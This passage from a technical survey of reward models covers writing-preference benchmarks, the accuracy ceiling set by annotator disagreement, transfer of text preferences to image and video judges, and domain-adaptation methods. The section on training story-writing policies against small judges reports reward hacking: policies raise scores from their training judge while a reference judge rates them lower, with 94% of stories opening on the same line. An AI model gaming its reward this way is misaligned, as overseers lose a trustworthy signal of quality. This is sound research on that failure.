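5. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least 1 point and the lengths were not too far apart.

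The "length-matched" responses are only loosely matched. Chosen English responses average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). The guidelines for a score of 1 also mention rigid templates and awkward word choice, so some rejected responses may have obvious faults.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar, for mathematics | 46.8% | 53.5% |
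| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7%, close to guessing, and the generative ones about 65%. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging writing probably requires explicit reasoning. They contrast the scalar average with 81.8%, which is one model's score in one language. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 59.8% for the same model on the English pairs. Using that score instead lowers the generative average to 61%. The best model in that paper's comparison, which writes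 a list of criteria for each request before judging, reached 63.2%, barely above the scalar RM-Mistral-7B.

The scalar average is also uncertain because AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out AceMath, which was never meant for writing, changes the average by less than a point.

All the models' scores varied by genre. Skywork-Gemma scored 82% on Chinese poetry and 22% on English scripts, but these percentages are consistent with groups of only 11 and 23 pairs, where a few judgments would change the score considerably. Chance is less likely to explain the results of the 14 language models that Ying and colleagues prompted as judges, because 13 of them scored below 50% on the English scripts, three as low as 17%. These models may share preferences that differ from the annotators', or those few pairs may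 be unusual.

Newer judges still make many errors on the benchmark. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), prompted language models scored between 51% and 64% on a sample of 263 pairs. Giving them a rubric, a written list of criteria, clearly helped only GPT-5.2. Many verdicts also depended on which text came first. Swapping the order changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on 62% of the pairs. Such a pair counts as half right, so the model's overall accuracy of 58% implies about 72% on the pairs where its verdict was stable. Kimi-K2.6's verdict changed on only 11% of pairs, but it was right on just 57% of the others.

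### Training on readers' votes

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) got much better results by training on preferences about stories. Their story pairs come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit community where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 later ones.

Votes also depend on how long a story has been online, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later. They required a vote difference of at least 25% and removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This filtering helped more than extra data. When a small reward model was trained on over a million pairs without length balancing, it levelled off at 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

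| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Best trained scalar model (Llama, 8 billion weights) | 78% |
| Best trained generative model, verdict only | 78% |
| Trained generative model, reasoning first | 72% |

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Ying and colleagues tested existing reward models without training any on pairs like those in their benchmark, whereas the LitBench models were trained on votes from the same community that supplied their test data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model can evidently learn to predict those votes, so the near-chance score of the Llama-based Skywork model on WritingPreferenceBench does not necessarily mean that its base model cannot judge writing.

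Training can't explain the whole difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on LitBench without such training, while the newer Claude 4 Opus scored 61% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench and 56% on the Chinese ones. WritingPreferenceBench therefore seems harder for a judge that wasn't trained for the task. Its texts come from language models and its labels from a few trained annotators, whereas people wrote the LitBench stories and many readers voted on them. Neither team tested its models on the other's pairs.

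Fein and colleagues tested their scalar model on AI-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the training generalizes. The evidence is weak because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than a typical pair. However, the 57% counts individual readers' choices, so disagreement among readers limits how high any judge could score.

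### What votes and scores measure

Reddit votes record popularity in one community. In 50 pairs that Fein and colleagues read, the winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, and the losing ones were often dry or confusing. Some of what predicts votes has little to do with quality. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to predict votes in the same community. Its chance of scoring a popular story above an unpopular one was 79% at first and fell towards 73% as they removed the influence of cues they considered unrelated to quality.

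They also had language models score stories on up to 144 written criteria, such as whether the rhythm holds when the text is read aloud. A model given only these scores reached 67%. Compared with 73%, that is about three quarters of the possible advantage over guessing, so the votes reflect some preferences that the criteria miss. The criteria missed nothing measurable in experts' lists of best stories. It is therefore surprising that rubrics helped so little on WritingPreferenceBench, whose annotators worked from written criteria.

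Experts and other readers also want different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modeled individual readers' choices from features of the texts and found two groups, roughly general audiences and literary experts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared excerpts by language models with excerpts by expert writers. College-educated general readers had an estimated 53% chance of preferring the style of a prompted GPT-4o, compared with 32% for readers with graduate training in creative writing. No single score can suit both audiences, and moving a reward model from one to the other is a criterion shift.

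### The accuracy that disagreement allows

Disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose each reader picks the more popular story of a pair with probability p. Two readers then agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)², so p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

A perfect reward model always picks the more popular story, so it matches a single reader with probability p, the share of readers who prefer that story. It matches the majority of three readers more often, because two readers can outvote one who prefers the less popular story.

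| Two readers agree | Best match with one reader | Best match with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | 73% | 82% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% |
| 85% | 92% | 98% |

In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), each pair of annotators agreed on the better of two stories 77 to 85% of the time. The first row corresponds to *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), where three annotators compared continuations from two very similar systems. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That equals 60.5% agreement if they chose each system equally often, though the test had only 20 pairs. These limits on accuracy are also slightly too high, because the same average agreement allows a lower maximum accuracy when some pairs are more contested than others.

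The limit therefore depends on which pairs a benchmark includes. Readers in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) agreed about highly rated stories and disagreed most about those with middling scores. The seven annotators in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) split four to three on some pairs because they valued different things, but agreed when one story was clearly better.

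WritingPreferenceBench requires two of three annotators to agree, but this removes few contested pairs, because if three people each prefer one of two texts, at least two must agree. The required gap in scores removes more of them. Chosen English responses average 2.9 points and rejected ones 1.6, so disagreement among annotators probably doesn't explain accuracies near 50%. Even in RMGAP, where the prompt states the desired style, the best reward model judged only 68% of the writing pairs correctly. On LitBench, by contrast, 78% may be near the limit, since a later judge with 32 billion weights, trained on about half as many of these pairs, reached 79%.

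*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar margins to pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed. A well-calibrated reward model would give the disputed pairs a margin near zero. Training a policy on the reward models' scores therefore pushes it strongly towards one side's taste.

### Training writers against a judge

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied what happens when a policy learns to write stories from such judges. All their models came from the Qwen3 family, and the experiment had four stages:

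1. They trained a reference judge with 32 billion weights on votes from LitBench. This is the judge that reached 79%.
2. The reference judge labelled other pairs of Reddit stories, and smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion weights learned from those labels.
3. A policy repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, a small judge chose between them, and direct preference optimization updated the policy.
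4. The reference judge compared stories from different policies and stages of training.

Half of the small judges gave only a verdict and learned by imitating the correct one. The others reasoned first and were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often at every size. In LitBench, by contrast, reasoning lowered accuracy, possibly because Fein and colleagues trained their model to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight judge to imitate a larger Qwen3 model's reasoning, it reached only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for reinforcement learning.

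The ranking usually reversed when the judges were used to train policies. The table shows the Elo rating of the best policy trained with a verdict-only judge minus that of the best policy trained with a reasoning judge. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Policy weights | Judge weights | Lead with verdict-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
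| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Verdict-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, five of them clearly. The intervals don't cover variation between training runs, because each judge type had only one run per setting. More training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate but worse for training a policy. One judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did later at 82.3%.

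Some policies learned to get higher ratings from their training judge while their ratings from the reference judge fell. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 late in training, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use separate scales, so only their directions are comparable.

The two types of judge were also trained differently, so the reversal doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The result may also depend on the reference judge, which gives verdicts without reasoning and was trained in the same way as the verdict-only judges. If they share mistakes, the reference judge would overrate the policies trained with those judges. Raychev and colleagues had another Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it chose the story from the verdict-only side in 42, which is compatible with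 no difference. No people judged the stories. The reference judge's 79% accuracy was measured on stories by Reddit users, and the LitBench scalar model's modest result with crowd workers gives reason to doubt that such accuracy carries over to AI-written stories.

High ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. For a policy and a verdict-only judge with 4 billion weights each, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage began with the same line. The judge compared only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt, so it could not detect that the policy opened nearly every story the same way. Its training pairs came from a community of many writers, so they would rarely have paired a fresh opening with one that appeared in thousands of other stories.

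## From text to images and video

When a user uploads a photo of a food tray and asks what is left on it, a reward model has to check the answer against the photo as well as read it. The answer is still text, so preferences learned from text, such as a preference for relevant answers, might carry over. That would help developers, because preference pairs with images are scarce and expensive.

Transfer is possible because developers usually build a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, around an existing language model. A separate network, the vision encoder, converts the image into lists of numbers called features, and an adapter passes these to the language model. Some adapters convert the features into the format of word representations, so the language model processes them like extra tokens. Others, including the one in Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, add layers that mix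 the features into the language model's internal states. Either way, the language model's layers can have the same structure as those of a text reward model.

### Merging two models without training

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, built image reward models by arithmetically combining the weights of existing models. They merged Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion weights) with a text reward model (8 billion). Both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so every weight in the language layers of one has a counterpart in the other. The merged model takes its vision encoder and adapter from Llama 3.2 Vision, its scoring layer from the reward model, and its language layers from a mixture of both. *DogeRM* (2024) had merged reward models with models specialized in a text domain.

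The simplest mixture is a weighted average. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the original Llama, 1.4 in the vision-language model and 0.8 in the reward model. An equal average is 1.1, which keeps only half of each model's change from the original. Task arithmetic adds the changes instead:

merged = original + λ · (vision − original) + λ · (reward − original).

With λ = 1, both changes count in full, and the result is 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. Two refinements, TIES and DARE, deal with changes that interfere with each other. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where the rest have opposite signs, keeps only the positive or the negative ones, whichever have the larger total size. Here it would keep +0.4 and give 1.4. DARE drops a random share of the changes and scales up the others to compensate, for example doubling them after dropping half.

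Li and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 pairs of answers about images. They also had each judge pick the best of eight answers on TextVQA, which involves reading text in photos, and on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In one version of MMMU-Pro, the question appears only inside the image. The table shows the results for the reward model Tulu-2.5-RM.

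| Judge | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro, question as text | MMMU-Pro, question in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 48.2% | 29.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, prompted | 42.9% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 19.8% |
| Text reward model, no image | 38.9% | 42.6% | 29.8% | 21.4% |
| Text reward model with a written description of the image | 43.8% | 43.2% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| Merged by averaging | 51.0% | 54.7% | 27.8% | 22.1% |
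| Merged by task arithmetic | 57.9% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 22.7% |
| Merged by TIES | 56.2% | 64.2% | 29.1% | 22.6% |
| Merged by DARE and task arithmetic | 59.7% | 58.8% | 30.3% | 22.4% |

On VL-RewardBench, the best merged model beat Llama 3.2 Vision by 17 points and the text reward model by 21. Those two models did worse than chance, so the merged model was only 10 points better than chance. On MMMU-Pro, merging made little difference. When the question was in the image, giving the text reward model a written description of the image worked better than any merge.

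The text reward model did worst on hallucination pairs, in which one answer mentions things that are not in the image. It was right on only 31% of them, perhaps because invented details make an answer look more thorough. Given an image of a food tray with only fries left, it preferred an answer that listed two hot dogs and some fries, while all the merged models preferred the correct answer. The model merged with DARE and task arithmetic was right on 61.7% of hallucination pairs with the image and 38.3% without it, so it does use the image.

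Merging sometimes failed badly. With a second reward model, Tulu-3-RM, TIES gave the best VL-RewardBench result of any merge (66.0%) but scored 28.3% on TextVQA, far below random choice. Removing the image barely changed the TextVQA score. Li and colleagues note that Tulu-3-RM was already weak on TextVQA, at 27.4%. TextVQA answers are single words or short phrases, which may be unfamiliar to a reward model trained on chat.

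Good settings are also hard to choose. Li and colleagues picked λ and the share of changes to keep by testing on 400 image pairs, where the chosen merges were right only 52 to 58% of the time. Chance can move a figure based on so few pairs by 5 points, so the choice of settings depended partly on chance.

Llama 3.2 Vision may also be an unusually easy case for merging, because its developers kept the language model fixed while they trained the adapter. Merging might work less well for models whose language layers changed to accommodate images, but Li and colleagues tested only Llama.

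### Judges that got worse on video

Training on text can also make a vision-language model a worse judge. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 judges on 1,563 pairs of answers to questions about videos. Three of the judges were built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had no video in their preference training.

| Judge | Preference training | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | Written verdict | 54.6% |
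| Flex-Judge | Text only | Reasoning, then verdict | 34.6% |
| R1-Reward | Images | Reasoning, then verdict | 39.0% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | No video | Score | 60.5% |

Flex-Judge fell 20 points below its base model and R1-Reward fell 15.6 points, although R1-Reward does well on image benchmarks. Unfamiliarity with video can't fully explain these drops, because Skywork-VL Reward gained 6 points. LLaVA-Critic, a judge built on a different base model and trained on images, also gained 2 points at 7 billion weights and 5 points at 72 billion.

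Both judges that got worse write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so part of the loss may come from unusable verdicts. Flex-Judge scored between 30% and 37% in all five categories of *VideoRewardBench*. A judge that guessed, and gave no readable verdict on about 30% of pairs, would score in this range, but the paper doesn't report how many verdicts were unreadable. R1-Reward improved by 14.3 points when the researchers took a majority vote of nine sampled verdicts, swapping the order of the answers in about half of them. With up to 21 samples, its accuracy levelled off at about that of its base model. Much of its ability to judge video had therefore survived the training, even though its single verdicts were unreliable.

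Fine-tuning on text alone can also damage the use of images more directly. It changes the language layers, which have to work together with the adapter. Because the training loss is computed only on text, it doesn't rise if those layers get worse at using image features.

Reward models can lose some visual understanding even when their training data includes images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a small vision-language model, SmolVLM2, on preferences between generated images. Its accuracy on tests of visual understanding fell from 76.1% to 69.4%, and its accuracy on WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations, fell by 16.6 points. The model apparently didn't need all of these skills to choose the preferred image. Adding a set of training pairs called CrossPairs brought accuracy on the visual tests back to 73.6% without lowering accuracy on preferences.

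Another option is to leave the vision-language model unchanged and train only a scoring layer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained this layer to score an image's real caption above an altered one. This preserves the model's features, but the layer can still learn to use them in different ways. Two layers trained on separate halves of the data tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

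### Answers about pictures and pictures as answers

In a more controlled experiment, training on text did not harm judgments of video. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained scalar reward models from one base model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, on different kinds of preferences, keeping the vision and audio encoders fixed. The table shows accuracy on a benchmark where some pairs are ties.

| Training preferences | Text answers | Answers about images | Answers about videos | Generated images | Generated videos |
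|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 61.4% | 51.9% | 61.0% | 47.4% | 39.7% |
| Text answers | 74.3% | 54.7% | 66.4% | 45.4% | 43.9% |
| Answers about images | 74.5% | 59.6% | 66.8% | 41.5% | 48.8% |
| Generated images and videos | 52.3% | 45.8% | 51.5% | 58.9% | 64.8% |

The first row is not fully comparable with the others, because the trained models used whichever cutoff for declaring a tie gave the best test accuracy. Comparisons between the trained models are fairer. For answers about videos, training on text worked almost as well as training on answers about images. For generated images, training on text was 13.5 points worse than training on generated images and videos.

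A picture in the prompt is a prompt shift because the response is still text, whereas a generated picture is a response shift and usually adds criteria, such as whether the image looks realistic. The larger drop in accuracy on generated pictures fits the earlier finding that unfamiliar responses reduce accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. Transfer in the other direction also failed, as training on generated images and videos gave by far the lowest accuracy on text answers.

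### Text first, then captions, then images

If text supplies general preferences and images are needed mainly to connect them to pictures, developers could train on plentiful text first and on scarce image data later. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, trained a generative reward model this way, starting from the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B:

1. **Text.** The model imitated 40,000 written judgments, then practised on 400,000 text preference pairs with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts. The vision encoder and the adapter stayed fixed.
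2. **Captions.** It practised on 20,000 examples in which captions by GPT-5 replaced the images and videos. The researchers mixed in earlier text pairs to limit forgetting. The model then learned to reproduce its best caption-based judgments when given the picture itself, a step called distillation.
3. **Images and videos.** It practised on 20,000 examples with the original pictures and clips.

The researchers repeated the training with one part left out at a time. The table shows average accuracy over the three categories of VL-RewardBench.

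| Training | Accuracy | Change from full method |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.9% | |
| Without the text stage | 68.8% | −7.1 |
| Without practice on captions | 74.3% | −1.6 |
| Without distillation | 73.4% | −2.5 |
| Without the final stage | 72.6% | −3.3 |
| Ordinary training on the image and video data | 66.6% | −9.3 |

The text stage contributed most. Leaving it out lowered scores by 12.7 points on general requests, but only by about 5 on hallucinations and 4 on reasoning. This fits the idea that text teaches general standards for a good answer better than it teaches checking an answer against a picture. Part of the benefit may come from learning to write judgments in the right format, since removing the text stage also removed the 40,000 written examples.

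Without the final stage, the model still beat ordinary training by 6 points. But its training still included visual data, because the caption examples came from image and video preferences and the distillation used the pictures. Testing the model right after the text stage, with the same breakdown, would show how much transfers from text alone.

### Does image data help with text?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested transfer in the other direction, from images to text. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four text datasets and another on the same four plus three datasets with images. Adding the image datasets did not improve scores on *RewardBench* or *RM-Bench*, which contain only text. Ordinary language models of about the same size, trained on the text datasets, did better than both versions. The researchers therefore recommend a separate reward model for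 requests without images.

Image preferences can still help a reward model judge text. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on answers about images scored 74.5% on text answers, as high as one trained on text pairs. However, the image training set had more than twice as many pairs, and its responses were also text. Image data may therefore be able to replace some text pairs but add little when a developer already has plenty of them.

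*BaseReward* also shows more clearly where text preferences fall short on images. In its tests of training on one dataset at a time, the useful text datasets gave 58 to 63% accuracy on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, while the useful image datasets gave 78 to 96%. However, text data often matched or beat image data on a broader benchmark that includes mathematics and safety.

### Image judges in 25 languages

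A judge may have to handle images and an unfamiliar language at once. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate VL-RewardBench from English into 24 other languages, then prompted 22 vision-language models to choose the better answer in each pair, shown in both orders. Most of these models had not been trained specifically as judges, so the results measure how well they judge in each language but don't establish how well preferences learned in English transfer.

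| Judge | English | Average of 25 languages | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 76.7% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6% | 68.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9% | 62.2% | 58.5% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0% | 58.8% | 53.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.6% | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 50.1% | 49.5% | 52.5% |

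An average across languages can hide a large drop in one of them. Qwen3-VL-32B scored less than 1 point lower across all languages than in English, but almost 8 points lower in Kazakh, the only language in the test that Laskar and colleagues class as low-resource. Most judges had their lowest score in Kazakh, but the size of the drop varied. GPT-5 scored only 1 point lower in Kazakh than in English, while Gemma scored 10 points lower.

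LLaVA-Critic, a model trained to judge images, scored close to 50% almost everywhere. Laskar and colleagues interpret this as poor generalization, but only 69% of its outputs followed the required format, and they counted unreadable verdicts as wrong. If all the badly formatted outputs were unreadable, the model was right on about 71% of the correctly formatted ones.

Translation quality also affects the scores. With the weakest of three translation models, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 58.1%, a bigger drop than from English to Kazakh. But poor translation probably doesn't explain most of the Kazakh gap in the main results. If translation had erased the difference between good and bad Kazakh answers, GPT-5 should have scored much lower on them too.

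Swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy more in other languages than in English. The average change rose from 16 points in English to 31 in other languages for the InternVL models, from 5 to 10 for Gemma, and from 11 to 14 for Qwen3-VL. Laskar and colleagues averaged over both orders for the main results, which hides this instability, but it would affect the results of a developer who shows each pair only once.

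Laskar and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on translated image preferences that were separate from the test set. This raised its accuracy 10 points above what it scored when only prompted to explain its verdicts. They didn't train a comparison model on only the English originals, so the gain could come largely from learning to judge images rather than from the added languages.

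## Adapting a reward model to a new domain

If a reward model performs poorly in a new domain, the simplest fix is to train it on preference pairs from that domain. Developers often can't get enough of these pairs, especially in specialist fields and less common languages. They may still have unlabelled text, a few thousand labelled pairs, or a language model already trained on the subject. ANCHOR needs none of these because it works by keeping a reward model close to its pretrained state, but most of the performance drop from changing datasets remained.

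### Unlabelled text

A reward model trained on English pairs may separate good English answers from bad ones in its internal states, but not good Korean answers from bad ones. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that tries to align the Korean states with the English ones so that the same boundary between good and bad works in both languages. DIAL uses labelled pairs from a source domain (here English) and unlabelled prompts and responses from a target domain (here Korean).

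DIAL attaches two small networks to a language model. One is the usual scoring layer. The other, the critic, also outputs one number per response, but this number should differ between the two domains. Each training step has three parts:

1. The critic learns to give English responses higher numbers than Korean ones. A penalty limits how steeply its output can change between similar internal states.
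2. The language model adjusts its internal states to shrink the gap between the critic's average for English and its average for Korean.
3. The language model and the scoring layer learn from the English pairs with the ordinary preference loss.

Researchers call this training adversarial because the first two parts work against each other. The language model's own loss is

loss = preference loss on source pairs + λ · (critic's source average − critic's target average),

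where λ sets how much the alignment counts. With the steepness penalty, the largest gap the critic can produce approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the Korean states to make them coincide with the English ones as a group. At a distance of zero, no critic can tell the languages apart.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of shift, with Gemma 2B as the base model. The table compares DIAL with training on source labels alone and with training on target labels. The last row gives the rank correlation with human grades, and the other rows give pairwise accuracy.

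| Source | Target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers | Korean | 60.7% | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| | Thai | 62.7% | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| | Chinese | 62.7% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Reddit answers rewritten in formal English | The original answers | 67.0% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety pairs | The full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Short fragments of student essays | Full essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

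In all three languages, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. But the test was favourable to DIAL. Wu and Choudhury produced the target text by machine-translating the Reddit data, so the unlabelled Korean answers appear to be translations of the labelled English ones. A developer with such translations could simply copy the English labels to them, which is how the target-label model got its labels. Answers that Korean speakers wrote about other topics would probably be harder to align.

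DIAL helped least with the essays, closing about a seventh of the gap to training on target labels. Ordinary training with an added language-modelling loss did slightly better there.

Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL to update a reward model while a policy was learning from it. After each round of PPO, they treated the policy's latest responses as the unlabelled target. On XSTest, the policy learned when to comply and when to refuse faster than with a frozen reward model, and did better on held-out prompts. The test was small, with 227 training prompts and a 2-billion-weight policy. Longer training could cause a problem, because matching the policy's responses to the original data works best when both contain a similar share of good responses. As the policy improves, its share rises, and DIAL could push some of its good responses towards the bad ones in the original data.

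### Alignment with the wrong rule

Wu and Choudhury describe a case in which DIAL could align the two domains and still learn the wrong rule. The task is to pick the item that doesn't fit in a list. Each source list has four fruits and a vegetable, such as apple, banana, grape, orange and carrot, while each target list has four vegetables and a fruit. The model could learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit, which works on every source list but fails on every target list.

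Suppose training uses one right and one wrong answer from each list, and the internal states record only whether an answer is a fruit. Half of the answers in each domain are then fruits, so the critic can't distinguish the domains. The preference loss is also low, because the rule ranks every source pair correctly.

| Domain | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Vegetable, high score | Fruit, low score |
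| Target | Fruit, low score | Vegetable, high score |

This example also contradicts the theorem that Wu and Choudhury use to justify DIAL. They define a reward model's error as the average probability it gives to the wrong answer, and state that

target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) · distance between the domains,

where K limits how quickly the score can change. If vegetables score 2 and fruits −2, the source error is sigmoid(−4), or 1.8%. The distance between the internal states is zero, so the target error should be at most 1.8%. It is actually sigmoid(4), or 98.2%. The bound needs a further assumption, that responses with similar internal states are good in both domains or bad in both. Unlabelled text can't confirm this.

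The fruit-and-vegetable case is hypothetical, but Wu and Choudhury ran a similar test with five categories of food, where the odd item could come from any other category. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Training on source labels alone gave an average accuracy of 31.8%. DIAL raised the average to 55.9% and improved accuracy in all 20 combinations of source and target. When the source was fruits and the target was snacks, the source-only model scored 9.1%, which is below chance, so it had probably learned a wrong rule. DIAL scored 45.5% on the same pair.

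DIAL may have benefited in this test from training on four wrong answers for each right one. In the fruit-and-vegetable example, that ratio would make fruits 80% of source answers but only 20% of target answers, a difference the critic could detect. Preference pairs don't provide this signal because they contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

### A few labels

Labelled preference pairs from the new domain can provide direct counterexamples to a wrong rule the reward model has learned. In GENIES, a handful of these pairs often changed accuracy greatly. Developers can also use labels without retraining the reward model. RELIC, for example, used them to learn which examples to add to prompts in Indian languages.

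In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number of labels a reward model needs. GRAM is a generative reward model that reads a prompt and two responses and names the better one. It first learns, without labels, to write both responses one after the other from the prompt alone. It then learns from labelled pairs to name the better response. Wang and colleagues argue that the first stage teaches the model how responses relate to prompts and to each other, so it has less to learn from the labels.

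The second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain. If m is the model's margin in favour of the labelled response, the loss becomes

loss = −log sigmoid(m) + 0.1 · m.

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second grows with the margin, so the total is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, where the model assigns a 90% probability to the labelled preference. Training therefore doesn't keep increasing the margins on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Smoothing alone raised the *RewardBench* average of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 80.0% to 80.7%, and combining it with the first stage raised the average to 85.1%.

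Wang and colleagues tested whether the first stage needs text from the target domain by varying that stage's data and then training each model on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries.

| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs without summaries | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs with some summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

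Response pairs from other tasks gave most of the benefit, and pairs of summaries added another 7 points. However, the unlabelled pairs came from preference datasets with the labels hidden. Someone had already collected these pairs for comparison, so they may be more informative than two random outputs from a chatbot.

In a separate test, GRAM reached 75.6% on summaries with 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on 92,000. This comparison exaggerates how much labelled data GRAM saves, because GRAM had already trained on general preference labels from a dataset that includes comparisons of summaries.

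General preference data can also help when a developer has plenty of target labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tested this on role-play, in which a chatbot speaks as a character. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The predicted preference is the chance that one response gets the higher rating:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over all i > j of P(A is rated i) · P(B is rated j).

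If response A has a 60% chance of being rated 8 and a 40% chance of being rated 5, while response B is certain to be rated 6, the model gives a 60% probability that A is better. The role-play data consisted of 31,000 examples that experts had graded as good, normal or bad. One version of the model was also trained on these grades to rate good responses from 7 to 9, normal ones from 4 to 6 and bad ones from 1 to 3.

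The table shows the effect of adding an equal amount of general preference data. The overall score averages four measures, including pairwise accuracy and how often the top-scoring response is a good one. Random scoring would get an overall score of 43.9.

| Reward model | Role-play data only | With general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Ordinal ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal ratings, trained with grades | 65.4 | 70.2 |

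The general pairs that the paper calls unlabelled do have preference labels and lack only grades. The experiment also used a large set of 31,000 expert-graded examples. It therefore supports keeping general preference pairs when adapting a reward model, but doesn't show that a developer can do without labels. The Bradley–Terry model improved too, so the benefit doesn't depend on ordinal ratings. Some of the improvement may come from doubling the amount of data.

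### Models that already know the subject

Developers can download language models trained on worked solutions in mathematics or code. *DogeRM* combines one of these models with a general reward model by averaging their weights, the simplest of the merging methods that Li and colleagues later used for images. In the main experiment, the average gave 35% weight to the specialized model and 65% to the reward model. All the models were based on Llama 2 7B, and the merged model kept the reward model's scoring layer unchanged.

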